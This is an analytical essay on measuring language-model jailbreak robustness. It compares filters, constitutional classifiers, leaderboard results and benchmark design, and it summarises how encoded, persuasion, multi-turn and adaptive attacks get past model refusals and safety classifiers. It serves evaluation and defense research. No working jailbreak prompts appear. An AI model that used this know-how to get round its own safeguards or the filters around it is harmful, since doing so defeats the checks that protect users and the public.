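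These checks miss different attacks. An input filter may miss an encoded request that the main model can decode. An output filter doesn't need to understand the prompt, but it may miss an answer that the attacker has asked the model to disguise. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several checks because indirect wording often gets past text filters. It considers activation monitors harder to bypass in many cases. Evidence from Qwen2 supports this, since the model's harmfulness signal often stayed strong when a persuasion prompt kept it from refusing.

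Ordinary product settings also affect robustness. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by about 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. Someone using a product built on that model might not know whether its developer had turned reasoning on.

### How a filter can reverse the order of two models

Let m be the share of attacks that would succeed against the model alone, and f the share of those successes that the other safeguards fail to stop. Then

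ASR(system) = m × f

Here f is the filter's miss rate on only the attacks that beat the model, and it can be very different from the miss rate over all attacks. In an invented example, two models face equal numbers of persuasion and encoded prompts. Both have the same filter, which misses 90% of the persuasion prompts and 2% of the encoded ones.

| Attack | Model A alone | Model B alone | A with filter | B with filter |
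|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 20% | 5% | 18.0% | 4.5% |
| Encoded text | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Average | 15% | 35% | 9.1% | 2.9% |

*ASR in an invented example.*

Model A is more robust on average when tested alone, but model B is more robust once the filter is added. The filter stops almost all the encoded prompts, B's main weakness, but very few of the persuasion prompts that A is most vulnerable to. A developer who chose A for its better average would see about three times as many successful attacks as one who chose B.

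Multiplying the averages would give the wrong figures for both A and B and put them in the wrong order. The filter misses 46% of all the attacks, so the calculation would give 15% × 46% = 6.9% for A and 35% × 46% = 16.1% for B.

For any single attack, the filter doesn't change the order of A and B, because it misses the same share of each model's failures. Different filters can reverse the order. For example, an attack might succeed against one model 10% of the time and against another 30% of the time. If the first model's filter misses 80% of those successes and the second's misses 10%, the attack succeeds against the filtered systems 8% and 3% of the time.

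Multiplication can also make a product look much safer than it is. Suppose a model fails against 10% of attacks and its filter misses 10%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the model and filter fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% do. In general, for a model failure rate a and a filter miss rate b,

P(both fail) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5%, more than five times what multiplication gives. A positive correlation is likely if the model and the filter learned from similar examples, because an unusual disguise may then be new to both. Testers therefore have to run the attacks on the complete system instead of combining separate scores.

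### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Comparing one model with and without its filters shows what the filters add. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution here is a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. It might allow a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. The researchers used it to create the training data:

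1. They had a language model write prompts and answers for each kind of allowed and forbidden content.
2. They varied these examples by translating and rewording them and by putting them into the form of known jailbreaks.
3. They trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers, adding harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

The output classifier updates its estimate with every new token, so it can stop an answer partway through. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

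In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In the earlier formula, m is 86% and f is about 5%. Both conditions used the same model, so its safety training can't explain the difference. But Anthropic generated the prompts, and attackers who adapt to the filters may get past them more often.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance in that sample. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

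Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single one that would make an earlier prototype answer all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later system.

Anthropic then put an improved version of the classifiers online for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had made such attacks rare but still possible. Timm and colleagues date the classifiers' first deployment, with Claude Opus 4, to May 2025.

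In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a successor that addresses a weakness of the first design. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that is clear only in light of the question, so the new version reads the answer together with the conversation. Doing this for all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a lightweight first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system also uses probes on the main model's activations, which add little compute because the model has already produced the activations.

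The researchers report that the new design refused 0.05% of real traffic and used one-fortieth as much computing as their baseline, a classifier that reads every full exchange. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. These hours can't be compared directly with the 3,000 in the first test, because the testers, questions and rewards may have differed.

Davies, who leads safeguard testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has broken every frontier model it tested, including those with layered defenses, though the attacks now take much more work.

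Output filters could make a product's robustness depend less on the type of attack. A suffix, a role-play and a long conversation may work differently inside the model, but if all three produce the same dangerous instructions, the filter only has to recognize that text. However, a filter protects only against the subjects it was trained to recognize. A classifier trained on instructions for chemical weapons does not block fraud, so a product might rank first against every attack on one topic and rank lower on another.

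### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compares whole products on some of the subjects that developers guard most heavily. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of presenting the harmful request, such as a document to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona. Seventeen transform the text or turn it into another medium, and the last six are fixed follow-up messages. These blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

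The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested these 1,500 variants through the developers' APIs on five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They first tried each variant on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a variant a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for at least one subject.

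The short first stage saves money and should miss few strong attacks. If the requests are independent, a variant that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests, while one that works 20% of the time has about a 6% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
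| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | above $14,000 |

*Results from July 2026, from Timm and colleagues. The last two costs are estimated lower limits.*

No universal jailbreak turned up in 1,000 random tries against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some could still exist among the untested variants. If a share q of all possible variants were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be (1 − q)^1000, which drops below 5% once q exceeds 0.3%. Universal jailbreaks from this pool are therefore probably at least six times rarer on these two systems than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the observed share was 1.8%. Because both systems scored zero, this test can't show which is more robust.

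Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks under either search. Grok improved only on biology, where the expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. On each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

### How the two searches compare

Guided search multiplied the share of universal jailbreaks by about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini, but it did not change the order of the models. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five subjects, the average success rates of guided and random search had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, so both tended to succeed most on the same combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

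This is evidence that robustness does not depend strongly on how the attacker searches. It is weaker evidence about whether robustness depends on the attack family, because both searches used the same building blocks and spread their variants evenly over the 23 ways of presenting the request. GCG and TAP, which produce very different prompts, had a correlation of only 0.44 in HarmBench. The 0.93 correlation also comes from only two models, so much of it may reflect differences between subjects rather than a stable ranking of models.

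Some individual blocks affected the models differently. Timm and colleagues show three blocks that raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini for every subject, and three whose effect varied with the model and subject. Products can therefore have specific weaknesses even when their overall ranking is clear.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health." The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as GCG, because of their cost. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, against which fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. An adaptive attack could therefore change the leaderboard's top two places.

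### Refusals before the model runs

Timm and colleagues also sent the 360 harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model produced any output. Comparing these rates with the cost of a jailbreak gives some idea of what the filters contribute.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% / $102 | 1% / $307 | 1% / none | 100% / none |
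| Biological | 82% / none | 99% / none | 90% / none | 100% / none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% / $136 | 0% / $393 | 11% / none | 100% / none |
| Explosives | 0% / $164 | 0% / $316 | 8% / none | 100% / none |
| Cyber | 0% / $206 | 0% / $581 | 88% / none | 100% / none |

*Share of plain harmful requests blocked by the service, averaged over two sets of requests, and estimated cost of a universal jailbreak by random search, from Timm and colleagues. "None" means that the search found none, which puts the estimated cost above $14,200.*

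Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request, so this test doesn't show how the model itself would have responded. The blocking also makes it more likely that a filter caused the many empty replies Franco got from the same model, although that study included other kinds of harm.

Biology is the only subject on which the Grok and Gemini services blocked most plain requests, and the only one on which random search found no universal jailbreak for either. This suggests that their filters accounted for much of their resistance on biology. Yet a filter that stops plain requests may not stop disguised ones. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was the cheapest subject on which to jailbreak it. A universal jailbreak must work at least 75% of the time, so the successful variants must have got many requests past the filter that it would have blocked in plain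 form.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a service doesn't always need to block harmful requests before the model runs. Its service let through about 99% of the plain chemical requests, but none got a harmful answer in ten tries each, and no universal jailbreak worked. The table counts only blocks before the model runs, so it doesn't show whether the model refused or a later check stopped the answers.

The evaluation method may have made biology look safer than it was. An attack counted as successful only if three automated evaluators agreed that it had worked. On 600 human-labeled responses, they counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those error rates applied to every variant, a variant would have to succeed about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology, the evaluators missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about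 67% on average and would usually fall short of 75%.

The errors can't be spread that evenly, since hundreds of variants passed on other subjects and ten passed for biology on Grok 4.3. But the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. The miss rates were similar for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which makes the comparison between those developers fairer. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the 200 responses checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successes.

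### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are the total amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The costs by subject in the table above come from a second estimate, which assumes an attacker who checks each variant on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first reliable jailbreak. This estimate also gives near-copies of a jailbreak less weight than distinct ones, because ten versions of the same trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

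The two methods rank the models in the same order but the subjects in different orders. By average spending, cyberattacks were the cheapest subject on which to break Grok, at $24. By the second method, the figure for cyberattacks was $206, the highest of any subject on which the testers broke Grok. The adjustment for near-copies may explain part of the difference.

The choice of method also affects the headline comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* contrasts $58, an average, with more than $14,000, a lower limit from the second method. If both figures come from the second method, the limit is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the subject, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The real gaps could be larger, because it is unknown how far the two leaders' costs exceed the limit. In Timm and colleagues' checks, changing the assumptions altered the dollar amounts but never the overall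 order of the models.

None of these prices reflect account-level measures such as suspension. At Gemini's rate of 18 in 1,000, an attacker would try about 56 random variants on average to find a universal one, sending more than 440 harmful requests in the first check alone. A developer that noticed the pattern could suspend the account long before the attacker had spent $278. An attacker with several accounts might avoid this, and one who got a finished jailbreak from someone else could skip the search.

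FAR.AI's results for these models date from July 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. OpenAI again did better than Google in Gray Swan's November results, but the two groups' measures differ too much to show whether the gap has changed.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

FAR.AI tested only closed models, and its leaderboard doesn't measure how often products refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that covers both open and closed models, 56 at launch, and penalizes such refusals. The company, which publishes comparisons of AI models, combined four public tests with its own test of common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the first.

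The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or the abuse of children, so disagreements about what a model should refuse are less likely to affect the ranking. A combined score can still hide why two models differ, because one may lose points for answering harmful requests and the other for refusing harmless ones.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is meant to simulate a motivated attacker, who can run an open model without a filter but can't remove the developer's filters from Claude or Gemini. The comparison therefore measures how easily an attacker can misuse each model in the form available to them. It leaves out some of what open weights allow, such as using gradients or fine-tuning away refusals.

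The ranking doesn't measure which model has the better safety training. If a developer offered the same model with and without a filter, the filtered version could score higher on harmful requests even though the weights were identical. The ranking may also mislead a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter, which could change the order, as in the example of models A and B.

Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model, which makes the comparison of closed products with open models easier to interpret. Suppose a closed product's service blocks 60 of 100 attacks and its model refuses 35 of the 40 that reach it, or 87.5%. The product stops 95 attacks in total. An open model that refuses 90 of the same 100 attacks stops fewer than the closed product, but it may be more robust than the closed product's model.

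The 87.5% doesn't settle this, because the 40 prompts that got past the service were probably better disguised than the other 60. Without the filters, the closed model would have resisted anywhere from 35% of the attacks, if it complied with all 60 blocked prompts, to 95%, if it refused them all. To find out where in that range the model falls, the developer would have to run the same attacks with the filters off, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

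## Choosing and updating the attacks in a benchmark

If the order of the models depends on the attack, whoever picks a benchmark's attacks partly decides which model ranks first. Security Cube, the comparison of 13 attacks and 10 models by Xu and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be. Each row below averages only three of the 13 attacks.

| Attacks included | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max |
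|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Flip, PAP | **4.5** | 15.3 | 21.7 | 46.3 |
| ActorBreaker, AutoDAN-Turbo, CodeAttacker | 35.2 | 31.3 | **21.5** | 58.0 |
| PAIR, DrAttack, GPTFuzzer | 9.3 | **5.8** | 40.5 | 37.3 |
| LLM-Adaptive, ReNeLLM, GPTFuzzer | 25.8 | 28.5 | 30.3 | **5.2** |

*Average ASR in percent, calculated from Xu and colleagues. Bold marks the lowest of all ten models.*

Gemini's average is almost the same in the first two rows. Gemini moves from third place to first because o1-mini's average rises from 4.5% to 35.2%.

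There are 286 ways to choose three attacks from 13. o1-mini has the lowest average in 146 of them, Gemini in 71, Claude in 39 and Qwen2.5-Max in 27, with ties in the other three. Three attacks chosen at random would put o1-mini first only about half the time. The other six models never come first, so the choice of attacks only affects which of the four leading models wins. Qwen2.5-Max's wins are doubtful because they all depend on its 0% under ReNeLLM, which rose to 66% on new requests.

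### Variants of the same attack

A benchmark can count one weakness several times if it includes similar attacks. HarmBench includes three versions of GCG and two of TAP. The 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry, the comparison by Fang and colleagues, include four pairs of variants, each pair from a single paper. Eleven of the 30 place the request in a scenario, eleven scramble or encode it, and three present it as code or another formal structure. A weakness against scrambled or encoded text can therefore worsen a model's average much more than an equally bad weakness against code.

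A standard formula shows how little near-copies add. Suppose a benchmark has n attacks and the attack-specific part of a model's results has a correlation of ρ between any two of them. For estimating the model's general robustness, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attacks. Ten variants with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent attacks, and adding more variants could never bring the total above 1.25. Three unrelated attacks are worth three.

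Including two variants of the same attack has little effect on the average when the list of attacks is long. Counting the two JailCon variants as one attack would lower GPT-5.1's average over the whole list only from 29.5% to 27.3%. In a benchmark with five attacks, the two variants would carry 40% of the weight.

The usual remedy is to average within each type of attack first and then across types. Someone has to define the types, however, and attacks that look alike can give different results, as PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo did on Gemini. Testers could instead group attacks whose success rates rise and fall together across models, though with only ten models, estimates of those correlations would be rough.

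### Rules for choosing attacks

Benchmark designers can choose attacks by popularity, strength, coverage of different mechanisms, relevance to real attackers, or cost. Security Cube has enough data to try three of these criteria.

| Rule | Attacks it selects | Lowest average ASR | Second lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | ReNeLLM, ActorBreaker, LLM-Adaptive | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 17.3% | Qwen2.5-Max, 24.3% |
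| Low cost | CodeAttacker, Multijail, Flip | o1-mini, 11.7% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 22.8% |
| Coverage | All 13, with equal weight for each of seven types | o1-mini, 15.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 19.6% |
| Coverage, then strength | The strongest attack of each type | o1-mini, 21.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25.5% |

*Calculated from Xu and colleagues. Strength is the average ASR over all ten models, and cost is the number of tokens used against Llama 3 8B.*

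Results on popular attacks are easy to compare with earlier studies. Fang and colleagues, for example, considered only papers that report results on either of two widely used sets of requests. But developers have had the most time to train models against popular attacks, so a good score may reflect that training.

Strong attacks seem an obvious choice, since nobody learns much from an attack that always fails. But an attack can be strong on average and still fail to separate the best models. LLM-Adaptive has the third-highest average in Security Cube, yet it almost never worked on the four leading models. Xu and colleagues measure how evenly an attack's success is spread with

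CIPA = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

where αᵢ is the attack's ASR on model i. With ten models, the lowest possible value is 0.10, for an attack that works equally well on all of them. ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker score 0.11. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, the same as an attack that works equally well on about six models and never on the rest. An evenly spread attack is good for showing that a weakness is common, while an uneven one says more about how models differ. A benchmark meant for ranking needs some of both.

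Xu and colleagues say they aimed for coverage by choosing one or two attacks from each category. But four of their 13 attacks use strategies such as persuasion or splitting up the request, while only one, ActorBreaker, uses a conversation over several turns. ActorBreaker is one of the two attacks that o1-mini resists least, so the uneven coverage favors that model. Giving each type equal weight corrects for this, but o1-mini still ranks first because it does so well against several other types.

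Relevance to real attackers is the hardest rule to apply, because outside testers rarely know which jailbreaks people use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The proposal resembles CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. A benchmark could use such grades as weights, giving more weight to jailbreaks that are easy to use and unlock dangerous help. Near-copies might then deserve extra weight if attackers use them more often.

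Cost limits how many models a group can test and how often it can repeat the test. It can also rule out whole types of attack, which is why FAR.AI left adaptive attacks off its leaderboard. A cheap benchmark mostly measures resistance to harmful requests in simple disguises. That helps a developer check every new version of a model, but it is less useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

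Coverage is probably the best rule to start with, because it depends less than the others on which models are tested or which attacks are popular. Taking the strongest attack of each type then keeps the benchmark small. In Security Cube, this reduces the number of attacks from 13 to seven without changing the top two.

### The precedent from image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem and largely agreed on a standard set of attacks. In that field, an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that need no tuning for each new model. RobustBench, a leaderboard from the same year, uses it to rank defenses. A model gets credit for an image only if it labels the image correctly under every attack:

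robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ minₐ c(xᵢ, a)

Here c(xᵢ, a) is 1 if the model labels image i correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise.

Scoring by the worst case avoids the duplication problem, since an exact copy of an attack can't break any more images than the original. AutoAttack also uses the same search procedure on every model, looking for new changes to each image that fool that particular model. A stored list of jailbreak prompts isn't tailored to the model being tested.

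Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* why the approach doesn't carry over easily to language models. Simple algorithms that need little compute break defenses for image classifiers far more effectively than people can. Automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of compute and tuning, and often do worse than skilled people. A standard set of automated attacks is therefore much further from the worst case for a language model than for an image classifier.

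The test rules are also less clear for jailbreaks than for image attacks. Image researchers usually limit how far each pixel can change, so that the picture still looks the same to a person, and they can check the label exactly. Jailbreak researchers have no such limit on which prompts an attacker may write, and no exact label for whether an answer is harmful. Under worst-case scoring, the judge's false alarms would accumulate with each added attack. Scores can also bunch together near 100%, as they did for several of the defenses that Hu and colleagues tested.

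Even for image models, withstanding a standard set of attacks never proved that a defense was safe. Nasr and colleagues note that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

### Keeping a benchmark current

New attacks appear faster than researchers can add them to a benchmark by hand. Three projects have dealt with this in different ways.

JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores the exact prompts that attacks produced. Anyone can use them to test every model on the same text without repeating a compute-intensive search. But the stored prompts were built for older models, so running them on a new model shows whether those attacks transfer to it, not what a fresh search would find.

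The industry group MLCommons publishes a set of AI safety tests called AILuminate. Its jailbreak benchmark compares each model's answers with and without an attack. Maple and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, which is version 1.0. Version numbers let readers see which version of the test a score came from. Beyer and colleagues welcomed AILuminate's larger set of requests, since most jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500.

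Jailbreak Foundry automates the work of adding attacks. Its software agents turn a paper into a working test in five steps:

1. A planner reads the paper, and the original code if there is any, and writes a detailed specification.
2. A coder writes a program that follows the specification.
3. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends back any differences for the coder to fix.
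4. The system runs the finished attack in the paper's own setting and compares the success rate with the published one.
5. If the new rate is more than 10 points too low, another agent looks for the cause and revises the program once.

The process took 28.2 minutes per attack on average. Across the 30 attacks, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones on average, but the average size of the difference was 5.7 points. The 0.26-point average is much smaller because differences in opposite directions cancel out, so it shows only that the copies are not systematically stronger or weaker than the originals.

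Even that depends partly on the fifth step, which corrects only attacks that come out too weak. Six attacks went through it, and their average shortfall fell from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without this step, the overall average would have been one to two points below the published rates.

The quality of a copy also depends on whether the original researchers released their code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The success rate of one attack, GTA, was 48.6 percentage points higher with the code. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable code, so a low score for one of them could mean that the agents missed a detail rather than that the attack is weak.

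Automation makes it practical to add an attack within a day of publication, but it can't find unpublished attacks. Jailbreak Foundry also doesn't yet cover white-box attacks or attacks that use images.

### Patched prompts and training on the test

Once a prompt is public, a developer can block it without fixing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for this reason. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, they mostly wrote new versions based on each jailbreak's underlying idea. A benchmark could measure the effect of patching by running both versions. If a model resists the public prompt but not a new one that works the same way, its developer has probably blocked that specific wording.

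Developers can also train on a benchmark's requests, deliberately or because the requests have spread across the internet. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench, the models' average ASR fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench's requests and by 26.1 points on new requests chosen to be different. The models had evidently learned more than the specific requests, so new requests alone may not reveal that a model has trained on a benchmark. The fine-tuned models still had a higher average ASR on HarmBench (32.1%) than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.8%), so exposure to the benchmark probably doesn't explain all of the newer models' lead.

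Attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN try to force a model to open its answer with a set phrase, usually one that the benchmark supplies along with its requests. Beyer and colleagues point out that a defense trained on the same phrases can look very strong until an attacker chooses others. They suggest this is why R2D2 resisted AutoDAN fairly well but not PAIR, which relies much less on the set phrase. A model can also look more robust than it is by accident, if it naturally agrees to requests in different words and the set phrase is therefore harder to force.

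Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it takes its attacks from public red-teaming contests. These choices reduce both problems but make the results harder for outsiders to check. The items also don't stay fully secret when testers use a closed model through its developer's service, because the developer receives every prompt.

### Scores from different versions

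Replacing old attacks keeps a benchmark relevant, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Based on the Security Cube results, a switch from Best-of-N, Flip and PAP to ActorBreaker, AutoDAN-Turbo and CodeAttacker would raise o1-mini's ASR by 30.7 points and Claude's by 16.0, and lower Gemini's by 0.2, without any change in the models.

Adjusting scores for the difficulty of new attacks works poorly here, although exam boards do something similar by repeating some questions each year and adjusting for the difficulty of the rest. The average increase for these three models is about 15 points, and subtracting it from every new score would make o1-mini look much worse than before and Gemini much better. A single correction works only if the new attacks are harder for every model by about the same amount, and attack-specific robustness means they are not.

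The safest solution is to run the old models on the new edition. This costs money and is impossible once a developer withdraws a closed model. Even an unchanged attack needs the same software settings for its results to be comparable, as Beyer and colleagues showed in their tests of GCG.

When a rerun isn't possible, a dated record at least prevents false comparisons. Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results of its safety index in the original article and publishes newer ones on a separate live leaderboard. Fang and colleagues plan numbered releases of Jailbreak Foundry, with tests to check that older results stay comparable.

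### Attacks adapted to each defense

A defense may resist every attack in a fixed set, however well chosen, and still fail against an attacker who studies how it works. Nasr and colleagues tested this on 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf.

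The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they chose and tuned the attack they thought most likely to work. The success rate exceeded 90% for most defenses and reached 100% for circuit breakers, which had done well against most of the fixed attacks in their original test.

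This is strong evidence that good results against fixed attacks can be badly misleading. The researchers also checked every successful attack by hand, so judge errors are an unlikely explanation. But the results don't rank the 12 defenses. Each defense had its own test, mostly copied from the paper that introduced the defense, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable. They also gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

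Adaptive testing is fair in that every defense faces an attack designed for it, but the result also depends on the tester's skill and persistence. Suppose two defenses are equally weak and each idea a tester tries has a 20% chance of exposing the weakness. After three ideas on each defense, the tester has a 49% chance of having broken any one of them, so there is a 50% chance that only one of the two looks secure. After ten ideas, the chance of such a false difference is still 19%.

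One compromise is to standardize the search, as AutoAttack does. The same attacker model would test every target model with the same information and number of tries, but it could develop different prompts for each. PAIR and TAP already work this way, but Nasr and colleagues consider generic attacks with small budgets too weak because they aren't tailored to the defense being tested. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A standardized search would therefore still miss weaknesses that people can find.

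Fixed and adaptive tests suit different claims. Testers can show that a model doesn't resist every attack with a single attack that works, and they should be free to adapt it as much as they like. To show that two models rank differently depending on the attack, they need to run the same attacks on both, which is much easier with a fixed set. A practical benchmark could use a fixed set that covers many mechanisms, publish the result for each attack, and reserve the more resource-intensive adaptive tests for the models that score highest.
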